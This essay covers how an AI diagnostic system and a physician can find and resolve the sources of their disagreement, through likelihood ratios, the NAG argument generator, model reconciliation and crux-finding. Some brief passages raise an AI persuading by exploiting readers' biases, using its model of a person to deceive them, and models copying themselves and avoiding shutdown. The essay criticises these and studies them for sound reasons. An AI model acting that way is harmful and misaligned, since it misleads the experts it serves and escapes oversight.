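| Starting odds | 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 | 2 | 1 |
| A: fast pulse | × 4 | × 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B: low oxygen in the ambulance | × 4 | not seen (× 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Final odds | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 4 (20%) | 16 | 4 |

Half of the disagreement, two doublings out of four, comes from one line in the ambulance record, so the system should show the physician that line. If the physician agrees that low oxygen quadruples the odds, their estimate goes from odds of 1 to 4 (20%) to even odds (50%) without any argument about medicine. The physician might instead reply that the patient's fingers were cold, which makes these sensors unreliable. They would then have the same information as the system but disagree about what it means.

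The system should also ask whether the physician assumed the oxygen level was normal or made no assumption about it. If low oxygen occurs in 40% of patients with a clot and 10% of patients without one, its likelihood ratio is 4. A normal level occurs in 60% and 90%, so its likelihood ratio is two thirds. The oxygen level would therefore account for a factor of 6 between the two estimates if the physician had assumed it was normal, rather than 4, and other differences would account for less of the gap.

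The fast pulse calls for a different reply, because the physician can already see it on the monitor and mentioning it again is useless. On the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's definition of explanation, a fact the listener already knows can't explain anything to them. Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, discuss his example of Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. A close friend who already knows about the job needs to hear how often such workers get lung cancer, while someone who knows about asbestos but not about Mr. Johansson needs to hear about the job.

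So the physician needs evidence on how strongly a fast pulse indicates a clot. Suppose the system and the physician agree that 60% of patients with a clot have a fast pulse. The system's ratio of 4 then implies that 15% of patients without a clot also have one, while the physician's answer was 30%. A useful study would count fast pulses among patients without clots who are otherwise like the physician's patients. On a ward full of people with heart failure or infections, the physician's 30% could well be more accurate.

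For the starting odds, the system should present base-rate data, the frequency of clots in a defined group of patients. The choice of group can easily account for a twofold difference between the estimates. In the veterans' data, physicians tested 13.2% of patients for a clot. If all the clots found in the emergency department were in tested patients, about 1.7% of tested patients had one, over seven times the rate among all patients. A system that learned only from tested patients would set the starting odds far too high for everybody else. The physician's starting odds may also be wrong, because recent or memorable cases come to mind most easily. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* gives the example of a physician who has just seen a rare brain disease and suspects it first in the next confused patient.

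The same table is also worth filling in when the two agree, because the agreement may be a coincidence. A physician who started at even odds, gave the pulse a ratio of 4 and never saw the oxygen reading would also arrive at 80%, but would go up to 94% on seeing the ambulance record.

When there are only two findings, anyone can see what to bring up, but finding it in a long chart requires an automated search. If there are no data on a finding, the two sides may have to look for another question whose answer they agree would settle the disagreement.

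### Where the division breaks down

Pneumonia can cause both a fast pulse and low oxygen, so the two findings are probably not independent. Suppose low oxygen occurs in 40% of patients with a clot, whatever their pulse. Among patients without a clot, it occurs in 10% overall but in 20% of those with a fast pulse. Low oxygen still has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own, but only 2 once the fast pulse is known. Together the two findings multiply the odds by 8, so by its own figures the system should have arrived at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, instead of 80%.

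Dependence also makes it harder to say which finding is responsible, because a finding's ratio can change with the order in which the findings are considered. Whichever of the pulse and the oxygen level is considered first gets a ratio of 4, and the other gets 2. A physician and a system could therefore seem to disagree about the pulse when they had only taken the findings in a different order. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the order can affect the weights, and suggest choosing it from what is known about the dependencies or, failing that, at random or by size. The simplest remedy is to treat the pair as a single finding with a ratio of 8, though this makes the breakdown less detailed.

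A harder problem is that many experts don't reach a diagnosis by adding up findings. In Heckerman's experience, expert pathologists typically saw many features of a biopsy at once and made a diagnosis immediately. When he asked them for the features, they reported mostly those that confirmed it. Training them to do otherwise was difficult, and it was essentially impossible to tell whether it had worked. A physician may likewise have made up the 11, 60 and 30 afterwards to fit the 20%.

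One check is to ask the physician for a new estimate using a copy of the chart with a normal pulse. By the physician's own figures, 40% of patients with a clot and 70% of those without have a normal pulse, so the new estimate should be about 7%, or odds of 1 to 14. If the physician still says 20%, the pulse probably had little to do with their estimate, and a study about pulses won't change it. The check is less useful with an expert who remembers the first answer and wants to look consistent.

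Some systems can't supply the parts either. A network that reads scans takes in pixels, and no single pixel is a reason for its estimate. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest grouping pixels into patches, but they acknowledge that the probabilities are hard to estimate for images and that their method is of limited use there. Even if a patch's weight is accurate, a radiologist has little to dispute unless the patch contains something with a name, such as a blocked artery. A language model can readily generate starting odds and likelihood ratios in words a physician uses, but these, like its other written reasons, may not be what produced the 80%. The physician can at least multiply them to check whether they give odds of 4 to 1.

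When neither side can break its estimate down, a second expert can still give an independent opinion. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos, to work out what would happen if a second person who had not seen the AI's advice settled every disagreement between a first person and an AI. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI was correct, people who disagreed with it switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person chose that answer 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who had seen the advice and disagreed with it rejected it 80% of the time.

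These were choices between two answers, not probabilities, and the method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also relied on an AI that was usually right. In the disagreements, the AI was correct about five times for every three times it was wrong. If it had been right in only half of them, with the same rates of acceptance and rejection, the two methods would have scored almost the same, at 59% and 57% correct.

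## Searching for the facts that would change the expert's mind

A patient's chart can hold hundreds of entries, and most of them would not change the physician's estimate. Since the 1990s, researchers have been writing programs that search for the ones that would. Such a program needs a model of the subject, which the system already has, and a model of what the expert believes.

### The problem stated exactly

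Call the claim C, and let K be everything the expert already knows about the case. For any further set of facts F, the model of the expert predicts the probability that the expert would give to C after learning F. Somebody also has to choose a target range, which might be 75% to 85% if the system's own estimate is 80%. The task is to find the smallest set F of true statements for which

75% ≤ P_expert(C, given K and F) ≤ 85%

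"True" can only mean true as far as the system can tell, which causes trouble later.

K matters because a fact may partly repeat what the expert already knows. The physician has seen the fast pulse and estimates a 20% chance of a clot. Low oxygen would raise that estimate to 50% if it were independent of the pulse. But suppose the two findings overlap, and among patients with a fast pulse, 45% of those with a clot and 30% of those without have low oxygen. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5 instead of 4, the odds become 1.5 to 4, and the physician's estimate rises to only about 27%. A system that ignored the overlap would predict 50%, and its designers might mistake the physician's correct estimate for stubbornness.

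The overlap also changes which facts are worth mentioning. Suppose the physician and the system agree about the starting odds and the pulse, and their estimates differ only because the physician hasn't read four entries in the chart. The figures are again invented, and the findings are independent except for the pulse and the oxygen level.

| Unread finding | Ratio on its own | Ratio once the fast pulse is known |
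|---|---|---|
| Operation three weeks ago | 4 | 4 |
| Swollen calf | 4 | 4 |
| Low oxygen in the ambulance | 4 | 1.5 |
| No pain on breathing in | 2/3 | 2/3 |

All four findings together multiply the odds by 16 and bring the physician to the system's 80%. The operation and the swollen calf together have the same effect, so they are the smallest set that works. In the middle column, the calf and the oxygen reading look just as good, but they would bring the physician only to 60%. The three findings that favour a clot would bring the physician to 86%, which is higher than the system's estimate because the set omits the finding that counts against a clot. The upper limit of the range rules out that set.

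Four findings can form only 15 sets, so a program can try them all. Twenty findings can form more than a million, so a program for real charts needs a way to skip most of them.

### How NAG builds an argument

Researchers at Monash University wrote NAG, the Nice Argument Generator, one of the first programs of this kind. In *Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis*, Zukerman, McConachy and Korb (1998) call an argument nice if it is both sound by the program's own standards and persuasive to the reader.

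NAG keeps two Bayesian networks. The normative model holds the program's best understanding of the subject, and the user model holds what the reader presumably believes. An argument uses only the propositions and links that appear in both networks. NAG calculates how much the argument changes belief in the conclusion, once with each model's probabilities. The change in the normative model is the argument's normative strength, and the change in the user model is its persuasiveness, or predicted effect on the reader.

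Each model has its own target range. McConachy, Korb and Zukerman explain in *Deciding What Not to Say* that the reader may need to become only moderately confident of a claim that the normative model strongly supports. A range can also be set low, to raise doubts in a reader who is too sure. The argument has to start from premises that both sides accept, or that the reader will accept from a source such as a standard reference work.

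In the main example, NAG has to argue that a large asteroid rich in the metal iridium struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. It starts from a short preamble, which mentions that the dinosaurs died out at around that time and that giant sequoias multiplied in California. The program then works in cycles:

1. It looks for propositions related to the ones already under discussion. Activation spreads from each concept to its neighbours in the network and fades with distance, in imitation of human attention.
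2. It searches its databases and rule collections for evidence that bears on those propositions, and adds what it finds to the argument.
3. It calculates the resulting belief in the conclusion in both models.
4. If both beliefs fall within their ranges, it trims the argument and presents it. Otherwise it adds the newly connected propositions to the discussion and starts again.

In the first cycle, NAG finds three lines of support for the asteroid, but the reader already accepts only one premise, that there are large iridium deposits of the right age. Belief in the asteroid falls short of its target range in both models. In the second cycle, NAG finds that material thrown up by an explosion could have obscured the sun and cooled the Earth. This connects the dinosaurs and the sequoias to the asteroid, and belief now reaches the target range in both models.

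The second cycle also finds a giant crater in the Gulf of Mexico, which NAG then deletes because the argument reaches its targets without it. A geologist who doubted the asteroid would surely rather hear about the crater than about the sequoias. The smallest sufficient set depends entirely on the user model, and if that model slightly overestimates the reader, the trimmed argument has no extra evidence to compensate. Readers may not want the minimum anyway. *Using Argumentation Strategies in Automated Argument Generation*, by Zukerman, McConachy and Korb, reports a study in which 35 people compared three versions of the asteroid argument. Most preferred the one that worked forward from the evidence, and participants said they liked it because it contained more information than the others.

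The two scores can differ. *A Bayesian Approach to Automating Argumentation*, by McConachy, Korb and Zukerman, gives the example of an argument that there is a copper deposit at Mineral Park, Arizona. After one cycle, the argument was persuasive enough because the user model gave great weight to the texture of the rocks, but it was not yet strong enough in the normative model. A program that aimed only to persuade would have stopped there, but NAG ran another cycle and added evidence about erosion in the region before presenting the argument.

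But a good normative score doesn't guarantee that the argument reflects all the evidence. To save time, NAG calculates the score over only the part of the network that the argument uses and ignores what it has classified as irrelevant. In the clot example, an argument from the three favourable findings would reach 86% in the normative model, although the whole chart supports only 80%. A system should therefore also compare the argument's figure with its estimate from the whole chart.

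### What happened when people read NAG's arguments

Zukerman and colleagues put the asteroid argument on the web and asked 32 people for their beliefs before and after reading it. Of those who had started with no opinion or the wrong one, 58% moved to the correct belief about the asteroid, 36% about the sudden cooling, and 92.5% about whether iridium is abundant in asteroids. Only the shift on iridium was statistically significant, and NAG had taken that fact from the *Encyclopedia Britannica*. So the experiment shows that people accepted a fact from an encyclopedia, but it doesn't establish whether they followed the argument from that fact to the asteroid.

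*Exploratory Interaction with a Bayesian Argumentation System*, by Zukerman, McConachy and colleagues, describes a later version of NAG that let readers question its argument. In one example, a fictional murder, NAG generated an argument that the suspect, Itchy, was innocent. Readers could ask the program to leave out a proposition, include another, or suppose that something was more or less likely than it had assumed. When one reader asked what would follow if there were an even chance that Itchy had been outside the victim's window, the case for innocence became weak. Testing changes like this is probably more useful to a specialist than the original argument, because it shows which premise to dispute.

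Sixteen current and former members of the researchers' department tried it. Their average belief in Itchy's guilt was 41% after the initial argument and 36% after questioning it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Their confidence in their own judgements fell after the initial argument, then rose after they explored it. Several complained that NAG had failed to consider relevant factors, and physicians would probably make the same complaint.

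These studies were tiny, and no network in the reported tests had more than 120 propositions, but they show that the search was practical. In the largest test, imitating attention cut the average time to build an argument from 131 seconds to 33. Across all the tests, NAG produced the same argument with and without this shortcut in all but one run.

### Leaving out what the reader will work out

To shorten an argument, NAG deletes a premise, recalculates the belief in the conclusion in both models, and puts the premise back if either belief is now outside its range. It also omits intermediate steps that the reader should be able to infer.

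McConachy and colleagues illustrate this with an argument that a fictional country, Phobos, is building nuclear weapons. One step in the argument, that Phobos is building nuclear reactors, is supported by reconnaissance reports. NAG sets the reader's belief in that step to 50%, adds the reports, and recalculates the belief using the user model. If the belief rises high enough, and the reader probably still has the reports in mind, NAG can mention the reports and leave out the step.

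Leaving out steps that the expert can infer suits a specialist, who doesn't need to be told that a swollen calf may mean a clot in the leg. It fails when the user model wrongly includes an inference that the expert would reject. If a physician thinks this patient's calf is swollen because of an old injury, the argument has skipped the point in dispute. An expert should be able to ask for the missing steps.

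### Planning around the reader's mistakes

NAG's user model doesn't assume that people apply Bayes' rule correctly. McConachy and colleagues adjust it for three common errors. People tend to overrate evidence that supports what they already believe and underrate evidence against it (belief bias). They exaggerate how likely very likely things are, and how unlikely very unlikely things are (overconfidence). They also neglect base rates. For a single piece of evidence, the predicted change in the reader's odds is

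odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio × belief-bias factor × overconfidence factor × base-rate factor

and each factor is 1 if the reader isn't making that error.

A well-known puzzle illustrates base-rate neglect. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a cab hits somebody at night. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says it was Blue. The starting odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85. The witness is four times as likely to say "Blue" if the cab was Blue as if it was Green, so the odds become 60 to 85, a probability of 41%. Most people answer 80%, which ignores how few of the cabs are Blue.

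A program with this information could abuse it. To make the reader 80% sure that the cab was Blue, it would only have to report the witness's account and leave out the 85%. NAG offers some protection, because the argument must also reach its range in the normative model, where the answer is 41%. But NAG's "system attitude" setting determines how far it will exploit the reader's mistaken beliefs. The published results use a "normal" attitude, which allows a small departure from what is normatively correct, and it is hard to see why an expert should tolerate any departure.

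The alternative is to correct the error. Of 100 such cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue, and would also call 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue. So 12 of the 29 cabs the witness calls Blue are Blue. A program that chooses this wording because it expects the reader to neglect base rates is accommodating the reader, since the argument works by removing that mistake.

NAG could already distinguish the two by setting all the error factors to 1 and recalculating the reader's predicted belief. If that belief stays within the range, the argument doesn't depend on the mistake. The argument that mentions only the witness would fail this test, because the prediction would drop from 80% to 41%.

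Belief bias is harder to handle fairly. Suppose the system is meant to move the physician from 1:4 odds to even odds, and its user model predicts that the physician will count contrary evidence at half its proper likelihood ratio. The system then looks for evidence with a ratio of 8 instead of 4. If the physician was weighing evidence correctly all along, this moves them to 67% instead of 50%. What looks like belief bias in a specialist may also reflect information the system lacks, in which case the extra evidence pressures someone who had a good reason to resist.

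### Reconciling two models

Researchers in automated planning developed a similar search while working on a different problem. A planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, preferably the most efficient one. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that explanations of plans relied only on the planner's own model, and called this a soliloquy. If a person has a different model of what the actions do, a good plan can look foolish. The paper proposed that an explanation should be a set of changes to the person's model that make the plan the most efficient one in that model too.

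*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to carry a block across a room. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. To an onlooker, tucking in the arm seems a waste of time. The shortest explanation is the single fact that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked in. To find this fact, the program starts from the onlooker's model and tries single changes, then pairs, and so on, until it reaches a model in which no plan is better than the robot's.

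But a further true fact can undo this explanation. If the onlooker later learns that the robot must also crouch before moving, the plan looks wrong again, because it contains no crouching step. The onlooker still doesn't know that tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch. If the explanation includes both of these facts, nothing else about the robot can overturn it. Sreedharan and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic. Finding the shortest one takes a longer search, which starts from the robot's model and works back towards the onlooker's.

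The same check would be valuable in medicine, where new facts arrive all the time. A physician who has heard about the operation and the swollen calf puts the probability at 80%. Learning that the patient has no pain on breathing in would lower it to 73%, and learning about the oxygen reading instead would raise it to 86%. The first two facts are therefore not enough to keep the estimate between 75% and 85%, but it would stay between 70% and 90% whatever else the physician learned from the chart. The check cannot cover test results that nobody has yet.

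Sreedharan and colleagues describe a user study in which participants judged a simulated robot's route through a building and could ask for details missing from their map. Most correctly identified whether the route was valid and whether it was the best one. In another study, participants gave the explanations themselves, and most gave the shortest complete one when asked to provide as little information as possible. So the idea fits how people explain things, at least when one map is right.

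Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) note in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* that there may be several shortest explanations, and that people value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. They also note that a person can have exactly the same model as the program and still disagree, because they can't do the same amount of calculation. A physician who knows every ratio in the table above might still multiply them wrongly, and would then need help with the arithmetic rather than another fact from the chart.

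### Facts to add and beliefs to withdraw

The search so far has only added facts, but sometimes the expert also has to withdraw a belief. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier, logic-based version of model reconciliation, in which the system and the person each have a set of statements. An explanation adds some of the system's statements to the person's set and removes some of the person's own. After both changes, the conclusion must follow from what the person believes.

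Their small example uses three letters. Here, *a* could mean that the patient had an operation last month, *b* that the patient has a raised risk of a clot, and *c* that the patient has a healing wound.

- The system holds: *a*; if *a* then *b*; if *a* then *c*.
- The physician holds: not *a*; if *a* then *b*.

The system can derive *b*, but the physician can't. The explanation consists of adding *a* to the physician's beliefs and withdrawing "not *a*". The system needn't mention that operations raise the risk, which the physician already knows, or the wound, which is irrelevant.

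The program uses each failed proposal to narrow its search for a smallest set of additions, so it doesn't have to try them all. It proposes a set and checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the program works out a group of statements of which any successful explanation must include at least one. Its next proposal is the smallest set that includes at least one statement from every group found so far. Because a proposal is never larger than these groups require, the first one that succeeds is as small as possible.

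In the probabilistic version, the person's statements have weights instead of being certain. The probability of a possible state of the world is proportional to *e* raised to the sum of the weights of the statements it satisfies, so a state is more probable when it satisfies more of the heavily weighted statements. In the worked example, *a* means that the patient has a clot in the leg, *b* that the patient needs a lung scan, and *c* that the patient takes an anticoagulant. The system's statements are *a*, *c*, and "if *a* then *b*". The physician gives weight 2 to *c* and weight 2 to the statement that *a* and *c* are never both true, because anticoagulants prevent clots. The physician has no view about the scan, so the physician's probability for *b* starts at 50%.

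Adding *a* and "if *a* then *b*" would make *b* certain. But the physician gives that pair of statements a probability of only about 10%, because *a* clashes with what they believe about anticoagulants. So the explanation also removes the physician's belief that *a* and *c* are never both true, which raises the pair's probability to 50%. In practice, the system should both report a leg clot and show that patients on anticoagulants sometimes get them.

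Vasileiou and colleagues score explanations with two measures adapted from I. J. Good. Explanatory gain adds up two improvements, in logarithms to base 2:

gain = log [ P(conclusion, given the additions) ÷ P(conclusion) ] + log [ P(additions, given that the withdrawn beliefs are false) ÷ P(additions) ]

All the probabilities are the person's. In the example, the probability of the conclusion rises from 50% to 100%, which contributes 1, and the probability of the additions rises from about 10% to 50%, which contributes about 2.4. The total is about 3.4.

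Gain alone does not measure how plausible an explanation is. For explanations that only add statements, explanatory power accounts for this: it is the gain plus the probability of those statements multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. If two explanations both prove the conclusion, but the person gives one a probability of 68% and the other 80%, their gains are equal and the second has more power.

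When an explanation includes beliefs to withdraw, the measures can give higher scores to explanations that the expert would find harder to accept. The less plausible the expert finds the added beliefs at first, the larger the possible gain. Explanatory power also adds the expert's probability for the beliefs to be withdrawn, so other things being equal, the score is higher when the expert holds those beliefs more firmly. The scores measure how much would change if the expert accepted the whole explanation, so they are a poor guide for a system looking for one the expert would readily accept.

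Vasileiou and colleagues tested the program's speed on planning problems, scheduling problems and random logical formulas, allowing 500 seconds for each. To simulate a person, they deleted some statements from a copy of the system's model and cut parts out of others. With 10% of the statements deleted, the probabilistic method solved 82 of 104 problems, and with 50% deleted it solved 74 of 102. The planning problems it solved took about 60 seconds on average in the easier condition and 90 in the harder one. That might be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis, although a hospital chart is a different kind of problem. Because the experimenters created the simulated people by damaging the system's model, the system was right wherever they differed from it.

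### If the system is the one that is wrong

Model reconciliation usually assumes this about real people. Vasileiou and colleagues explicitly assume that the system's model is the ground truth and that any belief of the person's that conflicts with it is false. In their logical framework, the system's conclusion is also certain and only the person's beliefs have probabilities, so the framework can't directly represent a system that estimates 80%, let alone one that should have estimated 40%. NAG can represent the 80% estimate, but it also uses its own network as the standard of correctness.

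The murder example shows how this affects knowledge that only the expert has. Suppose the reader knows that another suspect, Poochie, was seen at a toy store on the night of the murder, but NAG has no record of it. Zukerman and colleagues explain that the program leaves this fact out of its argument because it appears only in the user model. NAG's argument that Poochie was at the scene then produces a strong belief in the normative model and a middling one in the user model. The reader's alibi evidence could be the most important fact in the case, but it can't affect the program's own belief.

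Vasileiou and colleagues reply that the assumption is reasonable because the explanation comes from the system's perspective. Any adviser argues from what they believe. This is a fair defense of explaining a settled answer, but the physician and the system haven't settled on an answer.

The search produces specific statements that the expert can check. A physician who is asked to give up the belief that patients on anticoagulants don't get leg clots knows exactly what is in dispute and can ask for the evidence. Entries in a chart are easier to check than general claims, such as how often a fast pulse occurs in patients without clots.

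*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives the person more control. It also supposes that the two models may differ, but the person's questions add constraints to the planning problem. A physician could do something similar by asking for the system's estimate without the ambulance reading. If NAG's later version can't build a nice argument for the conclusion, it tries premises that only its own model supports, and if that fails it argues for the opposite conclusion. If the reader doesn't question the added premises, NAG records them as accepted, even though a busy physician's silence is poor evidence of agreement.

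The most direct remedy is to search in both directions, so that the system also looks for the smallest set of facts known to the expert that would bring its estimate into the expert's range. Suppose the physician knows that the patient takes an anticoagulant. If that fact again divides the odds by five, the system's estimate would fall from 80% to 44%. The search would bring the fact into the discussion, though it wouldn't settle how far the system should change its estimate.

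The requirement that the statements be true is the main ethical safeguard here. Without it, the same search finds the most effective lies. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this and devote a chapter of their book to how a system could use its model of a person to deceive them. Even with the requirement, a system with a bad model of the subject matter will produce false statements that it treats as true.

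### Using a language model for the search

NAG's designers built its networks by hand for each new subject, and McConachy and colleagues wrote that automating this would have to wait for further progress in machine learning. A language model can now do much of that work. It can read a whole chart, propose findings that the physician may have missed, and guess how a physician who already knows about the fast pulse would react to each one.

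The language model's guesses need the same checks that were built into the older programs. A language model can cite a finding that isn't in the chart, so another program should match every proposed fact to an entry before the physician sees it. If the model rates each finding separately, it will also repeat the overlap mistake and predict that the oxygen reading will bring the physician to 50%. It is better to have the model estimate how common low oxygen is among patients who have a fast pulse, both with and without a clot, and have an ordinary program do the multiplication. The predictions are easy to test afterwards if the system records the estimate it predicted, so that it can be compared with the one the physician gave.

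All of these searches are limited by how accurately the system models the expert. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the system has such a model from the start, and leave how to acquire it for future work.

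## Choosing what to ask when the expert's beliefs are uncertain

Suppose the system knows that the physician puts the chance of a clot at 20%, but not why. The physician may have missed the low oxygen reading from the ambulance, or may have seen it and distrusted it. The system needs a model of the physician's beliefs to search for the most effective facts, so it has to ask which is true. A busy specialist will answer only a few questions, so the system has to choose them carefully.

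### Learning what the expert believes

*Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) describes a program that builds its model of a person from the arguments the two exchange. The program starts by giving the same probability to every combination of true and false for the statements under discussion.

Take two statements, that the patient has a clot in the leg and that the patient needs a lung scan. There are four combinations, at 25% each. The system argues that the patient has a leg clot, that anyone with a leg clot needs a lung scan, and that this patient therefore needs one. Only one combination fits the whole argument, the one in which both statements are true. The physician rates their trust in the argument at 0.6, which the program converts to a probability, *p*, of 62%. Each combination that fits the argument then gets

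new probability = *p* × old probability ÷ total old probability of the combinations that fit

and the others share the remaining 38% in the same way. Now the physician replies, with 90% certainty, that there is no clot in the leg. The two combinations without a leg clot share 90%, and the other two share 10%. The program's figure for the physician's belief that the patient needs a scan has gone from 50% to 75% and back to 53%. It has learned that the physician rejects a premise, which is different from opposing the scan.

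The program converts trust to probability using a curve from prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under uncertainty in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones. At the setting that worked best, it converts "high trust", scored at 0.7, to a probability of about 83%.

Tang and colleagues tested the program on conversations about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event, with 143 valid participants. In each of up to three rounds, participants rated an argument from an AI assistant, picked one of five counterarguments, and ranked four views of the venue from most to least likely. The program's ranking correlated with the participant's at 0.75 or above in 55% of cases, compared with 46% to 50% for simpler versions of the method. With four views and no ties, a correlation that high means that the two rankings are identical or differ only by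 a swap of two adjacent views. A random ranking would match that closely one time in six, so the program did better than chance but only slightly better than the simpler versions.

A specialist would be harder to model than the participants, who had no history with the venue and chose their objections from a list. For a physician with twenty years' experience, it would be better to start with what most physicians believe than to treat every combination as equally likely. The update rule also completely replaces the old probability of an argument, so one careless answer can override several careful ones. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a single trust score doesn't show which part of an argument the person doubts. A physician who gives the scan argument a score of 0.2 may doubt the leg clot or the need for a scan, so the system should ask about each premise separately.

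One answer can also change several beliefs. Most programs assume that a person who learns a fact that conflicts with their beliefs will change those beliefs as little as possible. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, use psychological research and two studies of their own to argue that people first look for an explanation of the conflict, and then often revise more than they need to. A physician who hears that a patient on an anticoagulant has a leg clot might conclude that the patient has stopped taking the tablets, and then start to doubt the rest of the medication list. After the expert learns any surprising fact, the system should check its model of the expert's beliefs again.

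### Answering an expectation the expert hasn't stated

If there is no time for questions, a system can still address what the data would lead most people to expect. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2021) do this for decision trees in *Explaining Decision-Tree Predictions by Addressing Potential Conflicts between Predictions and Plausible Expectations*. Their program calculates how common each outcome is among past cases that share one fact with the current case, then looks for four kinds of conflict between those frequencies and the tree's prediction. Their examples use a tree that predicts whether a childcare centre will give a child a priority place, a place on the waiting list, or neither.

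| What one fact suggests | What the tree does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted outcome is unlikely | Predicts it, using the fact | 19% of children with "critical" childcare arrangements go on the waiting list, against 34% of all applicants, but the tree puts this child there |
| The predicted outcome is likely | Predicts it, ignoring the fact | 46% of children whose parents have challenging jobs get priority, against 32% of all applicants, but the tree reaches "priority" without considering the jobs |
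| A different outcome is likely | Predicts otherwise, using the fact | Children with good childcare go on the waiting list more often than they get priority (54% against 11%), but this child gets priority |
| A different outcome is likely | Predicts otherwise, ignoring the fact | Children whose parents have ordinary jobs go on the waiting list more often than they get priority (47% against 19%), but this child gets priority and the jobs make no difference |

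The program first confirms that the expectation is generally right, then explains why it fails in this case. For the third conflict, it adds that children with good childcare are almost certain to get priority if their parents have challenging jobs and the children's own health is average. A medical explanation might be that patients on anticoagulants seldom have clots, but this patient missed two weeks of tablets.

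In the evaluation, 83 people guessed the outcome of several cases, saw the tree's prediction, and compared a conflict-based explanation with a plain account of the tree's path. About half judged childcare cases, and the rest judged whether customers would leave a telephone company. Participants preferred the conflict-based explanation in 112 of the 205 childcare comparisons and the plain one in 45. In the 252 telephone company comparisons, they preferred the conflict-based explanation in 117 and the plain one in 78.

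The advantage was clearest when people had guessed differently from the tree. In the childcare cases where this happened, they rated the conflict-based explanations 3.61 out of 5 for making the tree's reasoning understandable, compared with 2.66 for the plain ones. In the telephone cases, the conflict-based explanations made people more willing to act on the prediction only if they had guessed differently. It didn't seem worth addressing the second conflict in the table, where the only surprise is that the tree doesn't use a fact, since people liked the plain explanation about as much.

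These results fit the idea that a person who disagrees wants their own reason answered. But the conflict-based explanations were about twice as long, and Maruf and colleagues could not separate the effects of length and content. They also couldn't recruit people with relevant experience, and they measured willingness to act on a prediction whether or not it was correct. A specialist may have something more complicated than a single background figure in mind, such as a drug interaction that the data don't include.

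### Finding a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would remove much of a disagreement. Suppose the physician attributes the swelling in the patient's calf to an old injury, while the system attributes it to a clot in the leg. An ultrasound could show which is right. The system asks the physician how likely a leg clot is, and how likely a lung clot would be with and without one.

| | Physician | System |
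|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ultrasound shows a leg clot | 1 in 6 | 14 in 15 |
| Chance of a lung clot if it does | 70% | 85% |
| Chance of a lung clot if it doesn't | 10% | 10% |
| Overall chance of a lung clot | 20% | 80% |

The last row is the average of the two rows above it, weighted by the chance of each ultrasound result. For the physician, that is 1/6 × 70% + 5/6 × 10% = 20%. For the system, it is 14/15 × 85% + 1/15 × 10% = 80%. If the ultrasound shows a leg clot, the estimates become 70% and 85%, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to 15. If it doesn't, both become 10% and the gap disappears. The physician and the system therefore disagree mainly about whether there is a leg clot, and agree closely about the lungs once that is known.

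The physician and the system can both keep their estimates until the ultrasound is done. The physician expects a normal result, which would lower the system's estimate to 10%, while the system predicts an abnormal one, which would raise the physician's estimate to 70%. A CT scan of the lungs would settle the claim directly, so a crux is useful only when it is quicker, cheaper or safer to settle than the claim itself.

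Asking only one side what would change its estimate isn't enough. Suppose the physician would stay at 20% whatever the ultrasound showed, while the system's figures were the same as before. Finding a leg clot would then widen the gap to 65 points. Consistency also limits how far anyone can expect their own estimate to move. A physician at 20% can't consistently believe that the ultrasound has more than a one-in-four chance of raising their estimate to 80%, because those cases alone would bring their average estimate above 20%.

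### A test on forecasters who disagreed about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this method on a much harder disagreement, between two groups of people. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with outstanding forecasting records, started with a median estimate of 0.1%. The eleven "concerned" participants, who included AI safety researchers, started at 25%. The odds implied by these medians differ by a factor of 333, compared with 16 for the physician and the system.

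For eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in one-to-one video calls. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view and help look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 33 questions. The participants made quick forecasts on these and longer forecasts on a few. They estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe given a "yes", and the researchers used these estimates to work out the chance of catastrophe given a "no".

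Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. Its value of information is how much a person should expect the answer to change their own estimate. Its value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's estimates. Because the two people usually disagree about how likely a "yes" is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. For the ultrasound, the odds are 1 to 5 and 14 to 1, which gives a probability of about 63%. At that probability, the ultrasound should narrow the gap from 60 points to about 9 on average.

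No question about AI came close to that. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The pair of participants with the median score on this question used the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
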